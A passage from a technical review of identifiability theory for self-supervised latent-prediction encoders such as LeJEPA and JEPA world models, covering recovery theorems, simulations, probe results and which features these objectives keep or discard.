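At $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.729. A feature whose variance is nine-tenths linear and one-tenth quadratic reaches 0.891. Since any curvature lowers the correlation, every output of an optimal encoder is a linear function of the factors. The outputs must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, so $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The renderer can be arbitrarily complicated, provided the encoder can undo it.

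The proof needs the factors to be Gaussian, but the outputs need only zero mean, unit variance and zero correlation, not a full Gaussian distribution. The result therefore also holds for the whitening that VICReg approximates. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking standard lemmas as given.

If the variables have unequal correlations between frames, an encoder can discard one of them and still achieve a lower prediction error. In the earlier example, the ball's colour $c$ never changed, while its position had a correlation of 0.8. An encoder could ignore position and output $c$ and $(c^2-1)/\sqrt2$, which satisfy the whitening requirement because they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Neither changes between frames, so the prediction error is zero, compared with 0.4 for the encoder that outputs position and colour. SIGReg would penalize the shape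 of this output distribution, because the first number determines the second.

For whitened outputs, the lowest correlation among the factors has to exceed the square of the highest. If colour had a correlation of 0.95, position would need a correlation above 0.9025. When Klindt and colleagues gave the factors unequal correlations, their encoder replaced the faster factor with a quadratic function of the slower one.

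### Why the factors have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for a wider class of worlds, where the factors' distribution can have any shape. The factors are still independent, both views follow the same distribution, and each factor changes by a deterministic step plus independent noise. If every whitened optimum is linear in such a world, the factors must be Gaussian.

The argument concerns the most predictable function of a single factor. This function is monotonic, so it preserves or reverses the order of the factor's values, but it is usually curved. It is linear only if the slope of the factor's log-density is linear, which is true only of a Gaussian distribution.

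The converse rules out perfect linear recovery in a non-Gaussian world, but an encoder may still come close. If a ball jitters at random between two walls at −1 and 1 and spends equal time everywhere, the most predictable function of its position $p$ is $\sin(\pi p/2)$, which stretches the middle of the track and compresses the ends. A ball at 0.5 gets the value 0.71. A straight line through this curve still accounts for 98.6 percent of the variance, so a linear probe would recover the position almost perfectly.

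Gaussian factors are not sufficient by themselves either. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a factor that follows a Gaussian distribution but flips its sign at each step whenever it lies between −1 and 1. They note that their first theorem does not cover this case, because it relies on the linear step $\rho z$. Other factors do not lie on a straight line. A viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and the joint angles of an arm wrap around. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* extends the theory to such curved spaces and shows that the Gaussian's unique status does not carry over to them in general. A regularizer whose target has the wrong geometry can force the encoder to distort the factors.

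### Encoders that fall slightly short

Trained encoders never reach the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bounded the recovery error of a nearly optimal one. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance of the outputs' covariance matrix from the identity. Then some rotation $Q$ satisfies

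$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z)-Qz\|^2 \;\le\; D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The denominator is the increase in loss from moving one unit of variance from a linear to a quadratic feature. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is 2 × (0.9 − 0.81) = 0.18, and moving the variance to higher-degree features raises the loss more. A gap of 0.01 therefore allows at most 0.056 units of nonlinear variance. The second term allows for a linear part that is not quite a rotation. With perfect whitening it adds 0.003, for a bound of about 0.059. This is the total over all outputs, so for two factors with a combined variance of 2 it is about 3 percent of the variance.

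The guarantee weakens when the two views are nearly identical. At $\rho = 0.99$, each unit of curvature adds only 0.0198 to the loss, and the same gap gives a bound of 0.76. The bound is also hard to apply outside a simulation. With photographs, one can measure the loss and the covariance, but calculating $\delta$ requires the true $\rho$ of the process that generated them, which may not fit the assumptions.

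### Simulations and a robot arm

The main score in the tests is $R^2$, the share of variance in the true factors that a linear probe can explain from the encoder's outputs. Klindt and colleagues first tested worlds that met their assumptions, in which an invertible neural network scrambled between 2 and 4,096 Gaussian factors. A linear probe on the scrambled data scored about 0.75. After training with either SIGReg or VICReg, $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 factors. With 4,096 factors and batches of 256 examples, it fell to about 0.66, because the batches were too small to estimate so many variances and correlations. With batches of 1,024, SIGReg scored 0.9994.

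These encoders had an advantage because their architecture was the exact inverse of the scrambling network. This tested the theory separately from whether an ordinary network could find the inverse. In smaller tests, ordinary four-layer networks recovered two or eight factors with an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

One of the scrambling functions is a spiral that rotates points further the farther they are from the centre. It turns a Gaussian cloud into another Gaussian cloud, so the scrambled data already satisfy the SIGReg regularizer, and only the alignment of the two views favours unscrambling them. When Klindt and colleagues gave SIGReg half the weight in the loss, $R^2$ dropped to about zero.

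The theorem also assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as the world has factors, a condition nobody can ensure for photographs. With eight factors and only four outputs, the encoder preserved a four-dimensional part of the factor space and lost the rest, giving an $R^2$ of 0.49. With too many outputs, the result depended on the world. In one world, the extra dimensions mostly collapsed. In the spiral world, they encoded nonlinear functions of the two factors, and a linear function of the factors then explained only 61 to 73 percent of the variance in the outputs. A probe could still recover the factors well, but someone inspecting the outputs would also find distorted copies of them.

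Klindt and colleagues tested recovery from images on the Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. They trained a convolutional encoder on 64-by-64-pixel images. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, $R^2$ was about 0.95 for correlations of 0.9 and above. They then took the angles from 10,000 episodes of a trained control policy and paired frames up to 64 steps apart. With these pairs, a linear function of the two angles explained at most half of the variance in the encoder's outputs.

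Reading the angles from the outputs worked better, but unevenly. With frames one step apart, a linear probe scored 0.71 for the shoulder but did not recover the wrist angle. With frames eight steps apart, it scored 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist.

Several assumptions fail here. The policy's angles are not Gaussian, the shoulder turns through more than a half-circle, and the wrist changes faster than the shoulder. The published correlations suggest that the unequal rates matter. At four steps, the correlation is 0.997 for the shoulder and 0.991 for the wrist. The square of the shoulder's correlation is 0.994, still above the wrist's, so a curved function of the shoulder angle may be more predictable than the wrist angle. The wrist's $R^2$ is only 0.43. At 32 steps, the shoulder's squared correlation is 0.920, below the wrist's correlation of 0.928, and the wrist's $R^2$ is 0.81.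 This is a rough check, because the squaring rule assumes Gaussian factors. The test images may also have lowered the scores, since even the encoders trained on the policy's poses were tested on poses drawn from the Gaussian.

For planning, Klindt and colleagues drew a straight line between the latent vectors of a start image and a goal image, then looked up the nearest stored frame at each point along it. With the encoder trained on Gaussian poses, the arm's path was about as direct as a straight line between the true joint angles, while the policy-trained encoder gave a longer path. No robot had to follow these paths, so the experiment tests the geometry of the latent space rather than control.

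### Photographs

The theorem can't be tested directly on photographs, because nobody knows the true factors behind them. Klindt and colleagues instead used ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations that mark yes-or-no properties, such as an unusual pose or background, in 43,603 ImageNet photographs. They trained linear probes on the vectors of several encoders and averaged the accuracy over the nine properties with more than 1,000 balanced samples, where guessing would score 0.5.

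| Probe accuracy | LeJEPA | DINO | iBOT | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.865 | 0.666 | 0.741 | 0.856 | 0.813 | 0.620 |
| Colour | 0.616 | 0.571 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.544 |
| Pose | 0.605 | 0.559 | 0.583 | 0.598 | 0.589 | 0.530 |
| Background | 0.594 | 0.559 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.578 | 0.532 |
| Mean of nine properties | 0.677 | 0.589 | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.545 |

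LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT, another student-teacher method, used the same architecture and training images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 trained on far more data, which makes LeJEPA's lead over them notable. But the comparison used only 64 dimensions per encoder. For LeJEPA, these were the outputs of its projector, a small network after the encoder, and the loss applies to these outputs. For the others, they were the 64 directions of greatest variance. Keeping only 64 dimensions discarded a larger share of the information from DINO and iBOT than from LeJEPA.

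Even without that complication, the table is weak evidence for the theorem. If the encoder recovered the factors linearly, a linear probe should predict them almost perfectly, apart from noise in the human labels. For pose and background, the probes were only about ten percentage points better than guessing. Probes with a hidden layer scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher, so a slightly nonlinear encoding does not explain the missing information. Even a good score would not distinguish an encoder that recovers the factors up to rotation from one that keeps them along with much else, because probes measure whether the factors can be decoded.

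### What a rotation leaves open

Even if the theorem applies perfectly and a trained encoder outputs $Qz$, each output can still be a mixture of all the factors, as Zheng and colleagues stress. Assuming that the factors are Gaussian makes it possible to undo the nonlinear rendering, but it also prevents linear ICA from undoing the remaining rotation $Q$.

If the factors changed at different speeds, with unequal but sufficiently similar correlations, the true axes would be the eigenvectors of the matrix of correlations between successive vectors, and a simple calculation after training would find them. With the same $\rho$ for every factor, that matrix is $\rho I$ and every direction is an eigenvector, so the calculation can't identify the true axes.

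A second proof by Klindt and colleagues suggests another way to determine the axes. It assumes that views differ by tiny random changes and that the map $h$ is smooth and invertible, with outputs that have the same distribution as the factors. An optimal map must then preserve all distances, whatever that distribution is. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the only rotations that leave the distribution unchanged are reorderings and sign flips, so the encoder would recover each factor in its own coordinate. However, the regularizer would need the true distribution of the factors as its target, and nobody knows that distribution. Other ways to determine the axes need additional information, such as a robot's actions.

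The rotation does not affect a planner that minimizes the distance to a goal, and Klindt and colleagues proved the same for any other objective that rotation leaves unchanged. A rule that limits only the wrist angle does depend on the rotation, so whoever writes it must first use labelled examples to find the direction in the latent space that corresponds to the wrist. The theorem also assumes that the planner has the correct model of how actions change the state, which a world model still has to learn.

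### Proofs for models with a predictor

LeJEPA compares two views directly, whereas I-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel each train a predictor. In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, adding a linear predictor or a small nonlinear one left $R^2$ between 0.987 and 0.989. They have no proof for training with a predictor, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a nonlinear distortion of the vectors without raising the loss.

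Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, proved a theorem that does include a learned predictor. Their objective adds up two terms over the time steps $t$:

$$\mathcal F = \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}) + H[z_t \mid z_{<t}] \Big)$$

In this formula, $z_t$ is the encoder's vector at time $t$, and $z_{<t}$ is the sequence of earlier vectors. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second term prevents collapse. It is the entropy of the vectors given their past, which measures how spread out they are. At the optimum, the predicted distribution matches the actual one.

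The theorem allows the true factors to depend on their past through any nonlinear function, but assumes that the added noise is Gaussian with constant covariance. The model's predictor must have the same form. The encoder must be invertible on the data, and the predictions must cover the latent space. Under these conditions, every optimum recovers the factors up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift.

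Noise that is the same size everywhere means the encoder has to use the same scale everywhere. Suppose random jitter moves the ball by about a centimetre wherever it is on the track. If the encoder compressed one end of the track, the jitter would look smaller there, and a predictor with one fixed noise size could no longer match the data.

This theorem covers worlds that the LeJEPA theorem excludes. If the track had two dips, the ball would spend most of its time in one or the other, and the distribution of its position would have two peaks. The theorem would still hold as long as the jitter is Gaussian. This does not contradict the converse of Klindt and colleagues, which concerns an objective without a predictor. But the recovery is weaker, because an affine map can stretch some factors and shrink others. Distances in the latent space may therefore not match distances in the world, and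 a planner that minimizes distance to a goal may choose different actions than it would using the true distances.

The later theorem of Mikulasch and Zenke, on signals under nuisance, drops the requirement that the encoder be invertible. The three results compare as follows:

| | Klindt and colleagues | Mikulasch and Zenke, distribution matching | Mikulasch and Zenke, signals under nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
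| Distribution of the factors | Gaussian | Any that fits the dynamics | Any that fits the dynamics |
| Change over time | Linear, same rate for all factors | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise |
| Unpredictable detail in the data | None | None | Allowed |
| Predictor | None | Learned | Learned |
| What an optimum recovers | Factors up to rotation | Factors up to an affine map | Predictable factors through an affine readout |

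Mikulasch and Zenke tested their first theorem by simulating a dot that moves in a plane under nonlinear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and rendering it as images with an added swirl. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an $R^2$ of 0.94. They also tested training with a stop-gradient, as V-JEPA does, which they interpret as a rough approximation of the entropy term. This recovered a simpler system with linear dynamics well, with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but recovered the nonlinear system only approximately, so the exact theorem does not extend to V-JEPA as people train it.

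The requirement that the encoder be invertible is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for latent prediction, which is that the encoder can leave out details such as blades of grass. Mikulasch and Zenke suggest that encoders may discard less than people assume, because their vectors often have hundreds of dimensions, while natural images are estimated to vary along only tens. A theorem for encoders that discard information would still be more useful.

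### Telling a noisy signal from noise

Such a theorem has to deal with two kinds of unpredictability. The ball's jitter is part of the signal, because where the ball is now affects where it will be next. Knowing the flicker of a faulty camera, however, doesn't help predict anything. Mikulasch and Zenke call this kind nuisance. Formally, an observation $x = g(s,n)$ combines a signal $s$ and a nuisance $n$, and the context $c$, such as earlier frames and actions, carries no information about $n$ beyond the information it carries about $s$.

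By this definition, nuisance is whatever the context does not help to predict, regardless of whether people find it important. If a steady wind bends the grass the same way from frame to frame, the bending is signal because the context helps to predict it.

For Gaussian noise around a learned prediction, Mikulasch and Zenke proved that every optimum allows an exact readout of the signal:

$$s = Az + b$$

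The contexts must vary enough to move the predicted signal in every direction, and the noise must affect every direction too. The strongest assumption is that training reaches a perfect optimum. At that optimum, the vectors retain all the information that the context and the signal share, so no part of the signal is lost, and the model matches their distribution exactly, which fixes the signal's form up to an affine map.

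The theorem does not guarantee that the encoder discards the nuisance. If the latent space has more dimensions than the signal, the extra dimensions can hold nuisance, and someone who looks at the vectors without labels may find either signal or nuisance. The signal's own axes also remain undetermined unless the size of the noise in each factor varies with the context, in which case Mikulasch and Zenke can prove recovery of individual factors. Their proof reuses the older idea of changing statistics.

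In simulations with 15 nuisance variables, the result depended heavily on the entropy estimator. With 20 signal variables, two of the four estimators gave an $R^2$ of 0.98 and 0.99, while the others reached only 0.67 and 0.44. Under the theorem, all four are ways to maximize the same quantity, so the differences come from estimation and optimization.

Mikulasch and Zenke also trained on pairs of rendered images in which some factors of the second image, the signal, depended on those of the first with a correlation of 0.9, while the others varied freely. When the signal was the object's position, rotation and colour, the best estimator recovered all seven factors with an $R^2$ above 0.9. When the signal was the lighting and background, the encoders recovered most of it, but the best estimator also kept part of the object's position, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.64 along one axis. They attribute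 this to the convolutional encoder, whose architecture makes position easy to represent.

In the last experiment, a simulated one-legged robot hopped in front of changing colours and background noise. Linear probes could recover the robot's state from the vectors of the predictive models. When the same model also had to reconstruct the images, the probes could no longer recover the state, but they could recover some of the nuisance information. The decoder was too simple to model such complicated noise, so a better one might have harmed the representation less. Still, the comparison supports the original reason for predicting vectors instead of pixels.

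### Theory that fits practice

Reizinger and colleagues called for a different kind of identifiability theory in 2025, before these three theorems appeared. In their view, a guarantee is useful only to the extent that it describes what happens in practice or leads to a theory that does. They want theorists to base the worlds they assume on observations of real data, and to explain the course of training as well as the optimum. Two of the four authors, Balestriero and Klindt, later worked with LeCun on the LeJEPA theorem.

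That theorem answers one of their questions, whether methods without contrastive pairs can have such guarantees, but it does not explain how training proceeds. In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, $R^2$ stayed low for hundreds of steps and then jumped, passing 0.9 after a median of 500 to 1,500 steps, depending on the number of factors. They leave the reason for the jump as an open question.

Reizinger and colleagues also asked why the vectors a few layers before the end of a network are often more useful than its final outputs, to which the loss applies. This matters for LeJEPA because the theorem covers only the projector's outputs, while people usually keep the encoder's vectors after training. Klindt and colleagues found that the projector's outputs were close to an isotropic Gaussian, with variance spread over the equivalent of 91 percent of their 64 dimensions. The encoder's 768-dimensional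 vectors were about fifty times farther from a Gaussian by the same test, and used the equivalent of only 8 percent of their dimensions.

Better tests would need images whose true factors are known. ImageNet-X has only yes-or-no labels, and Reizinger and colleagues propose rendering synthetic data sets on the scale of ImageNet. Researchers could then check which factors an encoder has recovered and in what form.

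## Which features latent prediction keeps and which it discards

The LeJEPA theorem assumes an encoder with one output for every factor. Real video contains more information than any encoder can represent, so the encoder must discard some of it. Advocates of latent prediction usually argue that it discards meaningless detail.

### Why dropping detail lowers the loss

Suppose a regularizer keeps the variance of every coordinate at 1. If a coordinate encodes a feature whose correlation between successive frames is $r$, the best linear prediction has an error of $1-r^2$. This error may be close to 1 for the position of a blade of grass in gusty wind, where $r$ is close to 0, but might be only about 0.1 for the position of a steadily moving car, where $r$ is about 0.95. An encoder with one free coordinate therefore gets a lower loss by encoding the car's position.

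This explains why encoders drop unpredictable detail, but being predictable is different from being meaningful. The pattern on a wall behind the car is the same in every frame of a video, so $r$ is 1 and the error is 0. If the wall differs between videos, so that the coordinate varies, storing the wall gives a lower loss than storing the car. By contrast, a traffic light that changes at random matters a great deal to a driver, but its next colour is unpredictable.

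### A dot in front of a fixed background

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested whether JEPAs learn the location of a moving dot when the background is noisy. Each sequence shows one dot moving around a square for 17 frames, and the model receives the dot's displacement as an action. The background is either random pixels or small photographs. "Changing" noise uses a new background in every frame, while "fixed" noise keeps the same background within a sequence but changes it between sequences. They trained JEPAs on a million sequences, using either VICReg or a contrastive loss, and then trained a linear probe to locate the dot from the learned representations.

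The probe could locate the dot in the JEPAs' representations when the noise changed but not when it was fixed, even though the team had tuned the training settings separately for every noise level. A model that reconstructed the frames still kept the dot unless the fixed noise was very bright. Adding a single dot that never moved caused a similar drop in the probe's performance on the JEPAs. The JEPAs had an advantage with changing noise because they handled more of it without new settings, which the reconstruction model did not.

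The failure follows from the loss. The encoder can copy some of the background's noise values into its vector, and the predictor can repeat that vector. The vector stays constant within a sequence, so the prediction error is zero. The copied values are independent and vary between sequences, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero too. This encoder therefore minimizes the loss without encoding any information about the dot. SIGReg would not prevent this, because the copied Gaussian noise, suitably scaled, matches its target distribution. Under Mikulasch and Zenke's theorem on signals under nuisance, such a background would also count as signal, since it is predictable from earlier frames.

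The problem in that 2022 toy experiment has since appeared in newer models. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well LeWorldModel captured each element of a game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. The error was 0.005 for the sky and 0.995 for the dinosaur. A random baseline scored 0.631 for the dinosaur, so training had made its representation worse. The paper's own objective, which targets visual changes, reduced that error to 0.051. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "physical representation laziness" in fast-moving scenes, which occurs even when SIGReg prevents collapse.

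A contrastive loss pushes vectors called negatives away from the prediction. The negatives usually come from other videos, so the background alone is enough to pick out the right vector. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, remedied this by taking the negatives from other moments of the same video. Every candidate then has the same background, and only the things that move can distinguish them.

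Gulati and Nemenman used a two-dimensional latent space for footage of a real pendulum, so they could see the effect directly. Without added noise, the vectors formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into clusters that reflected which video a frame came from, and the new negatives restored the ring. The remedy works only if each video covers most of the system's possible motion, and it is weaker when the noise changes over about the length of a video. Gulati and Nemenman did not test it on losses without negatives, such as those of V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel.

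### What depth adds

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, worked out how strongly a JEPA represents each feature and which ones it learns first. They studied deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices, so that the course of training has an exact solution. They also assumed that the data split into directions that do not interact. For direction $i$ of the visible input $x$ and the target $y$, the key quantity is the regression coefficient

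$$\rho_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \lambda_i=\mathbb{E}[x_i y_i], \quad \sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

This is the number by which one should multiply $x_i$ to predict $y_i$ best. If both have the same variance, it equals their correlation.

In a JEPA with an $L$-layer encoder and a one-layer predictor, the input and the target both pass through the encoder, so the encoder's scaling cancels out and the predictor alone has to multiply the feature by $\rho$. If all layers start with equal small weights, gradient descent keeps them equal, so each encoder layer also ends at $\rho$ and the whole encoder multiplies the feature by $\rho^L$. In a masked autoencoder with the same encoder and a one-layer decoder, the target is the raw data, so the encoder and decoder together have to multiply the feature by $\rho$. With the same initialization, each of the $L+1$ layers ends at $\rho^{1/(L+1)}$,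 so the encoder multiplies the feature by $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$.

| Encoder | Strength at $\rho=0.9$ | Strength at $\rho=0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, 1 layer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| JEPA, 5 layers | 0.59 | 0.03 | 19 |
| Masked autoencoder, 1 layer | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Masked autoencoder, 5 layers | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.6 |

Depth makes predictable features more prominent in the JEPA. With five layers, it barely represents the less predictable feature, while the masked autoencoder represents both features at similar strength.

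JEPAs and masked autoencoders also differ in the order in which they learn features. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), which applies these theorems to recordings of brain activity, compares two features with the same $\lambda$ but different $\rho$, which happens when one is noisier. With $\lambda = 0.45$, a feature of variance 0.5 has a $\rho$ of 0.9, and one of variance 0.9 has a $\rho$ of 0.5. The JEPA learns the first feature sooner, and the gap grows in deeper networks, while the masked autoencoder learns both at nearly the same time.

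It is uncertain how much of this applies to real networks, because the analysis leaves out nonlinear layers and interactions between features. It also has no whitening term, which would push the strengths back towards equality, so it describes I-JEPA better than LeWorldModel. In this analysis, a feature's strength does not depend on its meaning. A static background, for example, has a $\rho$ of 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so it keeps its full strength however deep the encoder is.

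### When reconstruction is the safer choice

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, also used linear models, but explicitly included irrelevant features in the data. Each image has a few important components and noise in the rest. Both distorted views of an image contain the same original noise. The distortions can add fresh noise of the same kind, with $\alpha^2$ times the original variance, so that the noise differs between views. Van Assel and colleagues calculated how large $\alpha$ has to be before the encoder drops the noise.

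Say the important components have variance 1, and the other distortions add 0.25 to it. Their correlation between views is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. For the noise it is $1/(1+\alpha^2)$. An encoder that matches views under a whitening constraint keeps the components with the highest correlation, so it drops the noise once $\alpha^2$ exceeds 0.25, however strong the noise is. A reconstruction model also gives weight to variance. For noise of variance $s$, it needs

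$$\alpha^2 > \frac{s}{0.8} - 1$$

With weak noise, such as $s = 0.5$, the right-hand side is negative and reconstruction needs no fresh noise. With $s = 100$, $\alpha^2$ must exceed 124. The two methods are equal at $s = 1$. Reconstruction is therefore safer when the irrelevant detail is weak and nobody knows how to vary it, and latent matching is safer when the detail is strong.

If $\alpha$ is below the threshold, neither method learns to ignore the noise, even with unlimited data, whereas a supervised model does with enough labelled examples. A JEPA trained on video has no hand-made distortions to adjust, so the footage determines what varies.

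Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on blurred, noisy or pixelated photographs. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the accuracy of linear probes fell by an average of 25.1 percent for a masked autoencoder, 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL. These results fit the theory for strong noise. However, DINO and BYOL match views and are not JEPAs in the narrow sense, and BYOL used a different type of network from the other two.

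### Features that help to predict others

According to all of these accounts, whether a feature is kept depends on how well it predicts itself. The random traffic light should therefore be discarded, and an experiment in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) seems to confirm this. In the experiment, a visual cue changed at random but determined which action would earn a reward. After training with four objectives that did not use the reward, including a JEPA's, a linear probe could read the cue with an accuracy of only about 0.51, barely better than guessing. The encoders had not collapsed, since their vectors still varied along the equivalent of about 40 dimensions. Including the reward in training raised the accuracy to 1.00. Reconstruction also kept the cue, but only by keeping every irrelevant distractor too.

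Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, point out what was special about this cue, which is that it did not help to predict anything else in the picture. They argue that a JEPA selects whole sets of features. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values at time $t$ of all features in a set $S$. An ideally trained encoder then represents

$$S^\star \in \underset{S\ \text{feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

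where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that the current values reveal about the next ones. A set is feasible if its values have exactly the entropy that the regularizer prescribes.

Suppose a light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist rides in the next step exactly when the light is green now. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's state predicts its own next value, so each scores 0 bits alone. Together they score 1 bit, because the light's current colour determines what the cyclist does next. If the latent space has room for two bits, this pair scores higher than two unrelated coin flips, which score 0, but lower than a static pattern with two bits of detail, which scores 2.

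Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs with only three latent dimensions on collages of small images. One collage contained a random two-coloured light and two images, and at each step a new image replaced one of the two. The more often the light determined which image was replaced, the better a probe could recover the light's colour from the latent representation, although its next colour remained random. In another collage, two pairs of images had to share the latent dimensions. When the researchers made one pair more predictable, the encoder kept more information about it and less about the other pair, even though the other pair's behaviour had not changed.

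The second result means that whether an encoder represents an object can depend on unrelated objects in the training data, so a list of one JEPA's features may not hold for the same architecture trained on other footage. However, these collages are far simpler than natural video, and the tests confirm only the direction of each effect.

### When the unchanging part is the interesting part

A preference for features that stay the same is useful when people want those features. In *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2025) generated 18 kinds of signal, which they call dynamical regimes, including sine waves, square waves, trends and random processes. Each signal stayed in one regime. They trained a JEPA to predict the vector of a 768-step window from the window that began 256 steps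 earlier.

The model received no regime labels, but its vectors formed clusters that partly matched the regimes. When an algorithm sorted the vectors into 18 clusters, 65.48 percent of them belonged to the most common regime in their cluster, compared with 38.81 percent for an autoencoder with an identical encoder.

Ruiz-Morales and colleagues explain this with the Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$, which turns any function $\psi$ of the current state into its expected future value:

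$$(\mathcal{K}\psi)(x)=\mathbb{E}[\psi(x_{t+\Delta})\mid x_t=x]$$

A function that is 1 inside a regime and 0 outside never changes along a signal, so $\mathcal{K}\psi=\psi$. An encoder that outputs such functions reaches zero prediction error with a predictor that repeats its input. Separating the regimes is therefore optimal, but a constant encoder also has zero error, so not every optimum separates them. A fixed background is also invariant, so the theory describes the same bias that kept the moving dot out of the representation.

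Ruiz-Morales and colleagues replaced the predictor with a single matrix $M$ so that they could inspect it. When $M$ started as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, it ended within 2.34 percent of the identity and moved the cluster centres by only 0.80 percent on average. When $M$ started with random numbers, training reached the same low loss and clusters still appeared, but $M$ became a dense matrix with no obvious pattern. They conclude that starting near the identity leads the model to a representation people can interpret.

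If the predictor $M$ leaves vectors unchanged, the latent space must hold quantities that persist over time. But multiplying all the encoder's vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ gives the matching predictor $AIA^{-1}=I$, so the regimes could be spread over the 32 coordinates in any way without changing $M$. By the same algebra, a change of coordinates cannot turn an identity predictor into a dense one, so the randomly started model must differ in some other way. For example, it may have learned features that change predictably.

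### Which latents are more useful for action

If latent prediction drops the right details, its vectors should help a robot more than vectors trained to reproduce pixels. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared six frozen encoders in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*. They trained the same type of network on top of each encoder to predict future vectors from a robot arm's actions, using about 60,000 demonstrations. Three of the encoders were trained to reconstruct pixels. The other three were V-JEPA 2.1, trained by latent prediction; Web-DINO, trained by matching views; and SigLIP 2, trained on images with text.

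| Encoder | Trained on | Policy success | Planning error, four steps | Action recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Pixels | 0.169 | 0.612 | 0.507 |
| VA-VAE | Pixels | 0.175 | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| Cosmos | Pixels | 0.244 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Latent prediction | 0.344 | 0.424 | 0.829 |
| Web-DINO | Matching views | 0.212 | 0.474 | 0.820 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 0.325 | 0.523 | 0.772 |

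Policy success is the share of a robot policy's attempts that two vision-language models judged successful. The policy acted inside the world model rather than on a real robot. Planning error is how far the actions found by a search were from the true actions. Action recovery is the correlation between the true actions and those a small network inferred from the encoder's vectors for two consecutive steps.

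V-JEPA 2.1 did best on all three measures. But SigLIP 2 nearly matched it on policy success, and Web-DINO nearly matched it on action recovery, so the advantage is not unique to latent prediction. With a larger prediction network, the VAE and Cosmos narrowed the gap in policy success but still had larger planning errors. The pixel-trained models tended to get objects wrong, such as a basket or a towel, while the others tended to miss geometry and contact, which matter for tasks such as opening a drawer. In one case, the V-JEPA 2.1 model did not open a drawer far enough.

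### Selection and arrangement

The linear solution by Van Assel and colleagues shows how little the choice of features says about their layout. Every optimal encoder that matches views has the form

$$W^\star = U\,Q_k^\top S^{-1/2}$$

Here $S^{-1/2}$ whitens the data, and $Q_k$ selects the $k$ directions that agree best between views. Together they determine which features the encoder keeps. $U$, which can be any rotation, determines how those features are spread over the coordinates. For reconstruction, the corresponding matrix can be any invertible one, so predicting pixels does not determine how features are spread over the coordinates either.

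Selection limits what later analysis can find, since no probe or choice of axes can recover the dinosaur from vectors that don't contain it. Sometimes selection also helps locate the features that were kept. In the deep linear model of Littwin and colleagues, features with different values of $\rho$ end up with different strengths, so someone without labels could look for them among the directions of greatest variance. A whitening regularizer evens out the strengths, so variance no longer helps locate the features.

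## Disentanglement scores and comparisons between training runs

Neither the loss nor the selection of features determines which axes a trained encoder learns, so researchers must measure them. They can score the encoder on images whose true factors they know, usually because a program rendered the images. They can also train the same model twice and compare the two latent spaces. This doesn't require knowing the factors, but two runs can agree without either having interpretable axes.

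### Two scores for a small encoder

Most disentanglement scores start from a matrix $R$ with one row per coordinate and one column per true factor. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the importance of coordinate $i$ for factor $j$. In DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, the importances come from a regression model that predicts each factor from all the coordinates. The disentanglement score $D$ then measures whether each coordinate matters for only one of the $K$ factors:

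$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1+\sum_{j}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad D=\sum_i \rho_i D_i$$

Here $\rho_i$ is coordinate $i$'s share of the total importance. A coordinate scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness applies the same idea to the columns, so it is high when each factor depends on few coordinates. Informativeness is the accuracy of the regression.

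The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues in the same year, takes one factor $v_j$ at a time. It finds the coordinate $z_a$ that reveals most about the factor and the runner-up $z_b$, and averages the difference over the factors:

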